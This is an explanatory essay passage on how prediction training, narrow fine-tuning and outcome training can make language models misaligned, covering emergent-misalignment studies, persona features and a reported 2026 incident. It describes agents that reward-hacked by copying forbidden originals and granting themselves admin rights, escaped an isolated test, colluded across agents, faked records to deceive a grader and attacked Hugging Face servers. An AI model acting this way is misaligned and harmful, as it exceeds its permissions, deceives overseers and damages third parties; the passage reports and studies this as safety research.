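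In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time. The predictor's total loss would then exceed that of any program in the set by at most that program's length in bits. Another participant thought this wouldn't prevent deception, because the bound applies to the total excess loss rather than to each prediction. If the bound is 1,000 bits, the predictor could give the truth a probability of one in a million about 50 times, and once might be enough. The best program within the length and time limits might also be a learned prediction method with aims of its own. Mesa-optimisation would then occur without any simulated universe.

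### From the ideal to a trained network

The universal prior gives some weight to every program from the start, including those with scheming inhabitants. Such a program keeps its weight as long as it predicts correctly. Gradient descent does not start with every program, so it would have to build a scheming agent from parts that each improved the predictions, or at least did not make them worse.

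Length also means something different in a network. A loop that runs a billion times adds only a few bits to a program, but a network with 96 layers can't run that loop while computing a single token, let alone simulate a universe until life appears. Christiano's argument depends heavily on programs that are very short and very slow, while a language model is very large and does a fixed, fairly small amount of work for each token.

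The argument shows that accurate prediction, even over a long period, can't rule out an agent inside the predictor. But a real network doesn't have to evolve one from a grid of cells. The web is full of novels and histories about people who keep their plans secret, so a network can learn about deception from this text. That knowledge helps it predict characters with many different aims, and none of those aims has to become the network's own.

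## Further training on narrow examples

A network that can predict characters with many different aims can also come to predict one of them too often, even without an internal goal. Fine-tuning uses the same prediction loss as base-model training, but usually counts only the loss on the answers. One would expect fine-tuning only on computer code to change the model's code and leave its other writing much the same.

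### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that this expectation can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples in which a user asks for programming help and gets code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. In one example, the code copies a file as requested but also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of this kind.

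The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same fine-tuning. The models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so fine-tuning hadn't just removed their safety training.

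Betley and colleagues first reported the effect, which researchers now call emergent misalignment, in February 2025. Turner, Soligo and colleagues write in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected.

The flaws alone don't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The important difference seems to be what an answer implies about its author. Somebody who provides flawed code for a security class is being helpful, but putting the same flaw in a beginner's program without saying so is careless or malicious.

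In another experiment, the training text contained only numbers. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

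### Base models

GPT-4o had already received a lot of training as an assistant, so the effect might have depended on that training. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model for code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a small web program for it to complete.

In this setting, the base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, well above that of the same model trained on secure code and also above that of the assistant version. Betley and colleagues counted only highly coherent answers and checked by hand that most contained something worse than insecure code. They warn that insecure code and misaligned answers can be hard to distinguish, because a script that displays "join my cult" is both a security flaw and a misaligned answer.

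Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, avoided this problem by asking models to complete ordinary sentences, which suits base models better. Two base models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but each did so in only one of two training runs.

So the effect doesn't seem to require assistant training, although the evidence for base models is thinner. This matters for the sceptic's argument because every stage of a base model's training used text prediction, with no reward for anything it wrote.

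### How one shift can lower the loss on every example

The usual explanation starts from the fact that a base model has to predict many kinds of author. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network predicts answers as a mixture of two authors, one careful and one malicious, and gives the malicious author a weight of w. Where a flaw could appear in a program, the careful author writes it 1% of the time and the malicious author 90% of the time. The network's probability for the flaw is then

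P(flaw) = 0.01 (1 − w) + 0.9 w

Suppose both authors supply a flaw 90% of the time when the user asks for one to show a class, but the malicious author answers a remark about boredom with dangerous advice half the time and the careful author never does.

| Weight w on the malicious author | Loss at an unrequested flaw | Loss at a requested flaw | Probability of dangerous advice about boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
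| 0.001 | 4.52 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.495 |

Raising w lowers the loss at every unrequested flaw, so all 6,000 examples push w in the same direction. Only the examples with file permission mistakes would strengthen a separate adjustment for those mistakes. When users request the flaws, w doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change it. This fits the result of the control experiment.

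The same shift wouldn't help in ordinary base-model training, because a permanently large w would worsen predictions for harmless pages. Fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer leaves out the harmless pages that would correct the shift.

But there is a narrow solution that fits the examples just as well. The network could raise w for programming requests and leave it alone everywhere else. To compare the two, let h be the network's internal activity on some input and a the change that makes the malicious author more likely. The broad solution replaces h with

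h + a

on every input, while the narrow solution replaces it with

h + g(x) a

where g(x) is 1 if the input x is a programming request and 0 otherwise. Since g(x) is 1 on every training example, the two solutions have exactly the same loss. They are like the two leap-year rules, which differ only on dates outside the corpus.

The narrow solution needs a condition that the broad one doesn't, and nothing in the examples trains the network to learn it. The network may also have learned from the web to represent an author the same way across subjects. If someone on a forum gives spiteful advice about cars, their advice about marriage is probably spiteful too, so a network predicts better if it uses the same information about the author for both. A training step on code that changes how the network represents the author would then also change what it writes about marriage, just as a step on "two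 cups of" can affect its predictions after "three heaped cups of".

### Comparing narrow and broad solutions

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues also looked for fine-tuning that avoids the broad effect, using an extra KL-divergence term in the loss. Such a term can penalise the network for changing its answers to ordinary questions, a penalty that is missing when it trains on the original examples alone.

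Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, instead kept the examples fixed and varied the learning schedule. They hoped some schedule would produce a network that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but they found no strong case of this. This suggests that such a network is hard to reach by accident, though a different search might still find one.

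The broad solution can also be very small. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues obtained the effect by changing a single weight matrix, using one pair of vectors. This would be hard to explain if each unrelated hostile answer needed its own adjustment.

The order of events fits the explanation less well. If a shift towards a malicious author were the quickest way to learn the insecure-code task, the hostile answers should presumably have appeared at about the same time as the model learned it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant broad misalignment. The average across the runs that became misaligned was also 93%.

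A small shift might begin early and go unnoticed until it is large enough to change whole answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found some support for this in the first training step of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, more than the step on the same code with an educational request.

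However, the difference was only about 7% of what the two steps had in common, and a step on harmless chat scored higher than the step on insecure code. The implied author seems to matter a little at the start, but less than other features of the text.

### Looking for the author inside the network

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for signs of a changed author in GPT-4o. They first extended the experiment to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions on each. All the datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible. They also found the effect when they rewarded a model for bad answers instead of giving it examples of them.

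To see what had changed inside the network, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into features. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's original training so that the features would reflect what the model had learned before becoming an assistant. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then added each feature to the original model's activity and measured how misaligned the model's answers became.

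The strongest of these features responded most to speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

The researchers chose the final ten features for their ability to steer the model towards misalignment, so their success at this is unsurprising. The more informative findings are that features chosen this way represent kinds of speaker, and that they worked across models trained on different subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such characters because this makes the bad answers more probable, which lowers the loss. The model then takes on the rest of the character's behaviour too.

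Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The models may therefore have learned the features from ordinary web text, although finding related documents doesn't prove that those documents created them.

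Nadaf tested this more directly. Before any fine-tuning, he gave the model the same answers twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. He used the differences in the model's internal activity to find a small set of directions that represented the speaker. Directions found in four unrelated subject areas overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

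When Nadaf removed these speaker directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no such effect. Adding the speaker directions to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The experiment is weaker support for the author account than it appears, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. A model that learns nothing from its examples can't generalise from them. The result shows that these directions matter for the training as a whole, but not that they matter only for the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects. The experiment also used only one model.

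The account also predicts that bad answers on several subjects should be better evidence of a bad author than the same number on one. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects did produce more broad misalignment. If misalignment spread only as a by-product of learning each subject, one might expect dividing the data to dilute the separate effects.

### Nineteenth-century birds

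If narrow examples can suggest an author to a model, that author needn't be malicious. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and others, included a test with harmless examples. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as though it came from the nineteenth century.

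The result is easy to understand as a change in the author the model imitates. A page that uses an old bird name was probably written long ago, by someone who would also write differently about medicine or transport. A general tendency towards bad behaviour doesn't explain this case, because there is nothing bad about using an old bird name.

Training on harmless facts can produce harmful results in the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that imply a particular persona among the kinds of data that have caused emergent misalignment. A filter that checks examples one at a time could miss such data, because each fact is harmless by itself and only the combination points to a particular person.

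### How often it happens

The best-known rate of hostile answers, 20% for GPT-4o, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still far above zero, but 20% is probably too high as an estimate of the model's general rate.

Rates also vary greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using three completions of each of 240 unfinished sentences. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both of which have more than 200 billion weights. Three of the others showed it in one of two training runs.

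Other datasets give stronger results in smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned responses from zero to 40.7%. So if fine-tuning on insecure code fails to make a model misaligned, fine-tuning on other data may still do so.

The proportion of bad examples also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 and found mild misalignment once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, even though the tests showed no misaligned answers at that level. This is consistent with the good examples limiting the shift without preventing it.

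Schreiber and Goldstein think that developers can mostly avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping before misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct kept getting better at the insecure-code task after misalignment had begun to rise. These findings don't directly contradict each other, since a developer might accept a model that had learned most of the task. Stopping early only helps, however, if someone is testing for misalignment.

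### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, and a damaged model may give harmful answers by mistake. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discarded answers with coherence below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. The coherence cutoff removes nonsense, but a damaged model's mistakes can still be coherent enough to pass.

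General damage to the model is a more plausible explanation for some experiments than for others. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed data written by people, the model became misaligned, with some incoherence. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached 40% misalignment with 99% coherence in a model with 14 billion weights. General damage can't easily explain that result.

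The scores also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. According to Domingues and colleagues, Gupta and others showed that changing the judge or threshold can substantially shift the reported rate for the same answers. An exact rate is therefore not very informative on its own, but a large difference between a model and its control is harder to dismiss if the same judge scored both.

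Domingues and colleagues made such comparisons with 3,202 test items, eight models and 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same questions. These models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the questions alone were not responsible. The researchers ran each fine-tuning only once, so their figures don't show how much individual results vary by chance.

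One control failed in Nadaf's experiments. After 375 training steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with educational requests. This is the opposite of the original finding. The rates are low and the model is much smaller than GPT-4o probably is, but the control is central to the claim that implied intent matters.

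### Format and distance

Similarity to the training examples strongly influences the effect. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of code. Li and colleagues rewrote training examples of medical advice as code, and examples of code as advice, while keeping their meaning. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

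Li and colleagues also measured how similarly the original model processed each test question and the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, models tended to give less evil answers to questions that were further from the examples by this measure, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is a predictable form of generalisation, and that describing it as a complete change to an evil persona is misleading.

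One test of the persona idea compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Among the instructed models, the average correlation between evilness and distance was close to zero, at −0.08. But that average includes a correlation of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so it doesn't establish that an evil persona is equally evil at every distance.

Different datasets change the network in different ways, which is a more serious problem for the idea of one evil persona. Medical and financial advice produced similar changes in Olmo-3.1-32B, but the changes from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that models with nearly the same overall misaligned rate could misbehave in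 very different ways.

These results are compatible with a version of the account in which the network represents many kinds of author and each dataset makes some of them more likely. They count against a single switch between a good author and an evil one. The kind of author who gives bad medical answers may not be the kind who writes insecure code. The inferred author might also influence the network's answers more when a question resembles those in the further training.

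Claims about easy recovery need similar caution. Wang and colleagues almost completely restored a model trained on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery after training on bad financial advice, with misalignment falling sharply after 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. This shows that a superficial difference between datasets can look like a change in a model's values, though it doesn't refute the result with secure code.

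### The predicted text of an inferred author

Emergent misalignment is a problem for the sceptic's argument even if the effect is uneven. The fine-tuning examples contain no advice to bored people, so the network can't learn from them how often such advice is dangerous and match that frequency. It has to extend what it learned from the code, and a hostile answer can be a reasonable extension if the code appears to come from a hostile author.

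In the two-author example, an ideal predictor might start with a probability of 0.001 that the author is malicious. The malicious author is 90 times as likely as the careful one to include an unrequested flaw in an answer. If the same author wrote two answers with such flaws, and the flaws are otherwise independent, the odds that the author is malicious rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 8 to 1. An accurate prediction of that author's next answer would then often be harmful, whatever the subject.

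An opening such as "We have your cat" makes a ransom note likely in much the same way, but in that case the evidence is in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the evidence is in the model's weights, so it can affect a conversation in which the user has typed nothing suspicious. The model's words may still be ordinary web text, since people have written many lines for villains, and are surprising only as a reply to an innocent question.

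The network doesn't need a goal of its own to behave this way. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and a model that praises dictators in one answer and suggests a crime in the next isn't obviously trying to achieve anything. The experiments are therefore evidence that a predictor can write harmful text, but much weaker evidence that a network chooses text for its effects. Even so, the premise that nothing changes the model after its training on the corpus matters more than it first appeared to, because a few thousand examples of ordinary-looking code can be enough to change which author the model predicts.

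## Training on results instead of on text

When developers fine-tune a model on insecure code, they still use the prediction loss to train it on text that somebody supplied. In outcome training, the model instead writes its own text, a person or a program rewards it, and gradient descent makes highly rewarded text more likely. The reward might depend on whether the model's code passes its tests or whether its answer to a maths problem is correct. It might also come from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two texts people would prefer.

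Training on results removes the basis of the sceptic's argument. The reward doesn't measure how closely the model's text matches the web, so the model can come to often write a kind of text that doesn't appear there at all. Developers train today's assistants this way, as well as agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Their output may still look like ordinary web text, but whether it does depends on what earns a reward and how far training moves the model from its starting point.

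### How a reward changes the model

Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x, and r(x) the reward for that text. The average reward is Σ π(x) r(x), where the sum runs over all possible texts. The gradient of π(x) equals π(x) times the gradient of log π(x), so the gradient of the average reward is

Σ π(x) r(x) ∇ log π(x)

Researchers call this the policy gradient. Nobody can add up the terms for all possible texts, but the sum is an average over texts that the model writes, so a training program can estimate it from samples. The program has the model write some texts and changes the weights to raise the log probability of each text in proportion to its reward. It usually subtracts the average reward first, so that texts with below-average rewards become less likely. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average value.

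If the model makes only a single choice, and the softmax turns its scores into probabilities, the policy gradient on the score of option k is

p(k) [r(k) − r̄]

where r̄ is the average reward. Prediction training instead pushes the score up by q(k) − p(k), where q(k) is the frequency of k in the corpus. That frequency no longer appears. The base model supplies the initial value of p(k), but nothing in this formula pulls the model back towards it.

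Suppose an agent has to make a failing program pass a test. In 99% of attempts it tries to repair the program, which works 30% of the time, and in the other 1% it rewrites the test so that anything passes. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the average reward is 0.307.

| What the agent does | Probability | Chance of passing | Gradient on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.99 | 0.3 | −0.007 |
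| Rewrites the test | 0.01 | 1 | +0.007 |

With steps of size 1 applied directly to the scores, the agent would rewrite the test half the time after about 80 steps, and almost always after a few hundred. If it had started by rewriting the test only once in a million attempts, it would take about 700,000 steps to reach half. So a behaviour that is rare in the base model can stay rare for a long time during training. The example assumes the agent never gets better at repairs. A real agent probably would, which would weaken the pressure to cheat.

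The reward also applies to every token of a text, including those written long before the result is known. An early choice that leads to a high reward becomes more likely, which gives the model a direct incentive to choose text for its effects. A base model's training did not reward it for steering a food blog towards a convenient ending.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

If reward were the only aim, the best possible model would write only the text with the highest reward, or several texts if they tied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since people don't want the same excellent story every time. In practice, this kind of training has made text less fluent and more repetitive in tasks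 such as translation and summarising.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from π to π₀

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This KL divergence is large when the trained model often writes texts that the base model would rarely write. The best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z

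where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole sequences of an agent's states. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π and π* are the same.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' theorem, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula multiplies each text's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A text that the base model could never write would stay impossible, but the softmax gives every text a nonzero probability.

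Suppose the base model writes a certain text once in a billion times, and the reward for that text exceeds the reward for everything else by 25β. Since exp(25) is about 72 billion, the text gets a weight of 72 after training, compared with 1 for all other texts together, so it makes up 72/73, or 98.6%, of the output.

| Reward advantage | Share of output |
|---|---|
| 10β | 0.002% |
| 15β | 0.3% |
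| 20β | 33% |
| 25β | 98.6% |
| 30β | 99.99% |

A text's rarity does surprisingly little to stop training from making it common. The text makes up half the output at an advantage of 20.7β, and making it a thousand times rarer would raise that figure by only 6.9β. At an advantage of 25β, the total KL divergence from the base model is about 20.4 nats, so the penalty is about 20.4β, which is less than the extra reward of about 24.7β.

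This is the ideal result, and a training run may never reach it, because the program can reward only texts that the model writes. If it samples 100 million texts, it has about a 10% chance of finding one with a probability of one in a billion. Partial rewards make the search much easier. If the text requires three unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand, a few thousand samples might be enough when the program rewards each step as the model produces it.

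Korbak and colleagues recommend distinguishing between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that training on human feedback is a special case of matching a target distribution. Developers could therefore specify other targets, such as the base model's distribution with all texts containing swear words removed.

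### Why impossible tasks matter

If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the penalty is weak, the ideal model gives nearly all its probability to texts that pass. Those texts keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model, so the result is close to conditioning the base model on success, much as announcing a win for White changed the predicted chess moves. If most of the base model's successful attempts are honest, the ideal model will usually succeed honestly too.

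Take an agent that tries to cheat 1% of the time and always passes when it does. The share of passing attempts that involve cheating depends on how difficult the task is:

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Share of passing attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

If a task is impossible, only cheating can earn the reward. A developer who accidentally includes such tasks in training therefore rewards cheating, even if the base model rarely cheats.

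### Picking the best of many samples

Developers can also use rewards without changing the weights. The program generates n texts and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two texts have the same reward, the KL divergence from the resulting distribution to the base model is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

because the chosen text's rank, measured from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, has density n u^(n−1) at rank u. For n = 1,000 the divergence is 5.9 nats. Ties can only make it smaller.

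This method also makes any particular text at most n times as likely as before. With 1,000 samples, the text with a base probability of one in a billion therefore appears at most one time in a million, however high its reward. The penalised optimum, by contrast, can make it almost the only output. To reach a divergence of 20.4 nats by selection, the program would need about 1.9 billion samples for each text it kept.

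### Rewards for cheating

In practice, the reward measures only part of what developers want. Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which people agreed on which of two texts was better only 68% to 72% of the time, so a reward model learns from rather unreliable judgements. It also makes mistakes of its own, and training can lead the language model to produce texts that the reward model rates too highly. Automatic tests avoid disagreements between people, but a model can pass them in unintended ways.

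Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026 gives clear examples. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored and copied it into its answer. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and changed the time, and it was rewarded too.

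When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was fairly ordinary, such as finding answers on public websites or in a program's earlier versions. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but some still get through. It adds that cheating is hard to separate from acceptable shortcuts because developers often want agents to find shortcuts.

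Rewarded cheating could also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. If successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, the policy gradient equals the gradient for predicting the model's own successful texts. A successful cheat therefore acts much like a fine-tuning example, and can make the model more likely to write as the kind of author who would cheat, as in emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in production training had led to misalignment.

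### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards it uses in its products. Some agents got out, reached the internet and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

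METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, about 1,200 found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

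Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the hidden codes without solving the tasks. They could apparently have passed by submitting these codes. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed that an automated grader would check their records and reject codes obtained that way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

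METR used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The system classified 97 of the agents as interested in information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as interested in finding solutions or earlier attempts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis, was one of the models involved.

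The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that such reservations rarely changed what the agents did, although one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had deliberately faked entries, apparently always as small tests of a way to deceive the grader. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

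In the incident, the agents wrote working code that broke into real systems, and they chose text for its effects, assigning work to one another in pursuit of shared aims. Some of their messages were also unlike ordinary web text, with capitalised abbreviations strung together into a single line. That format came partly from the improvised channel they used, so it is weaker evidence about the model than the content is.

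The agents' goals are less clear. The check they feared didn't exist, so they can't simply have been repeating a trick that had worked against it before. They inferred what might earn a passing grade and planned around that. But some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to give others information, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would be unlikely to do.

### What the two investigations found about the cause

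OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their original goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when they were allowed to reason more.

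These figures fit the calculation about impossible tasks. They come from a test, while the calculation concerned rewards during training, but similar tasks had appeared in training. On 8 May, for example, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a way to reach them and tried to break out of its restricted environment. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible, but says technical faults and the scale of training make such tasks hard to avoid.

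OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this resulted from training in which agents had official tools for working together. That would also help explain why some agents made sacrifices for the group.

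METR agrees that impossible tasks contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into using the intended flaw. METR also points to the number of agents running at once and the ability of some to work for days. But METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour or try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

The evidence that outcome training was a cause therefore comes from OpenAI's review of its own runs. The review shows that agents received rewards for breaking out of bounds and did so more often as training continued. This is fairly strong evidence of reinforcement, but it doesn't show how much of the July attack would have happened without those rewards. A comparison run with the faulty tasks removed would be a better test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports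 that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and has called for deeper investigations into how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents.

### Whether most output stays ordinary

A sceptic could accept all this and still expect trained models to write mostly ordinary text. The penalty keeps a model close to its base model, developers design rewards to discourage harm, and the habits learned from human writing remain in the weights. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

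A strong enough penalty does reduce cheating. The agent in the earlier example initially cheats 1% of the time and gets a reward of 1 for passing. On an impossible task, the ideal model cheats 99.6% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 2.7% of the time when β is 1. However, the stronger penalty also limits useful learning. On a task where honest attempts initially pass 30% of the time, the ideal model passes honestly 97% of the time with the weaker penalty and only 53% with the stronger one. Developers who want a much more capable model therefore have a reason to keep the penalty weak.

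Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. In one experiment they cite, the penalty increased the measured reward at a given KL divergence, but not what the reward was supposed to measure. Cohen and colleagues describe related work in which the intended reward eventually fell as training on the measured reward continued.

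The penalty also can't correct the weakness that Cohen and colleagues see in ordinary predictors, which assign some probability to actions people would never take. If the predictor gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, a trained model that copies the predictor exactly gets no penalty, yet its KL divergence from people's behavior is infinite.

The problem is worst in new situations. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever maximises the reward. All the existing data fits this hypothesis, just as the diaries up to 2020 fit a rule that fills later ones with threats. If the hypothesis takes 30 more bits to describe than the normal one, the universal prior gives it about a billionth as much weight. A reward advantage of 25β would again be enough for the hypothesis to dominate.

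In this model, switching to the reward-maximising behaviour adds at most about 21 nats to the total divergence from the predictor, however long the behaviour continues, because the predictor expects more of the same once it has begun. Over a million tokens, the average is at most about 0.00002 nats per token, so a developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the switch. Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data helps only extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

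To test whether these results matter for a real predictor, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Mixtral, an openly available language model, with a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour. The base model tended not to give simple behaviours a very low probability, so the trained model could adopt them without a large penalty, and it did. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the argument about uncertain predictors, but it doesn't show that the behaviour with the highest reward is usually simple to describe.

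Better rewards can address the problem more directly. After the incident, OpenAI said it would add reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour across its training runs, and set thresholds for stepping in when misalignment appears. This should reduce the kinds of cheating the company knows how to recognise. But a reward model can make mistakes, and training will favour any cheating it doesn't penalise. In the timestamp task, a reward model could easily have missed the cheating if it checked only the finished post, which showed exactly the time OpenAI had asked for.

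In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut agents' tendency to break into forbidden systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. So the training had not erased the model's more acceptable behaviour, and the right prompt could still bring it out. Even so, the same reduction would leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the July attack. Those agents joined after one of them found a way in and another shared it, so a small number could still cause serious harm if they could communicate.
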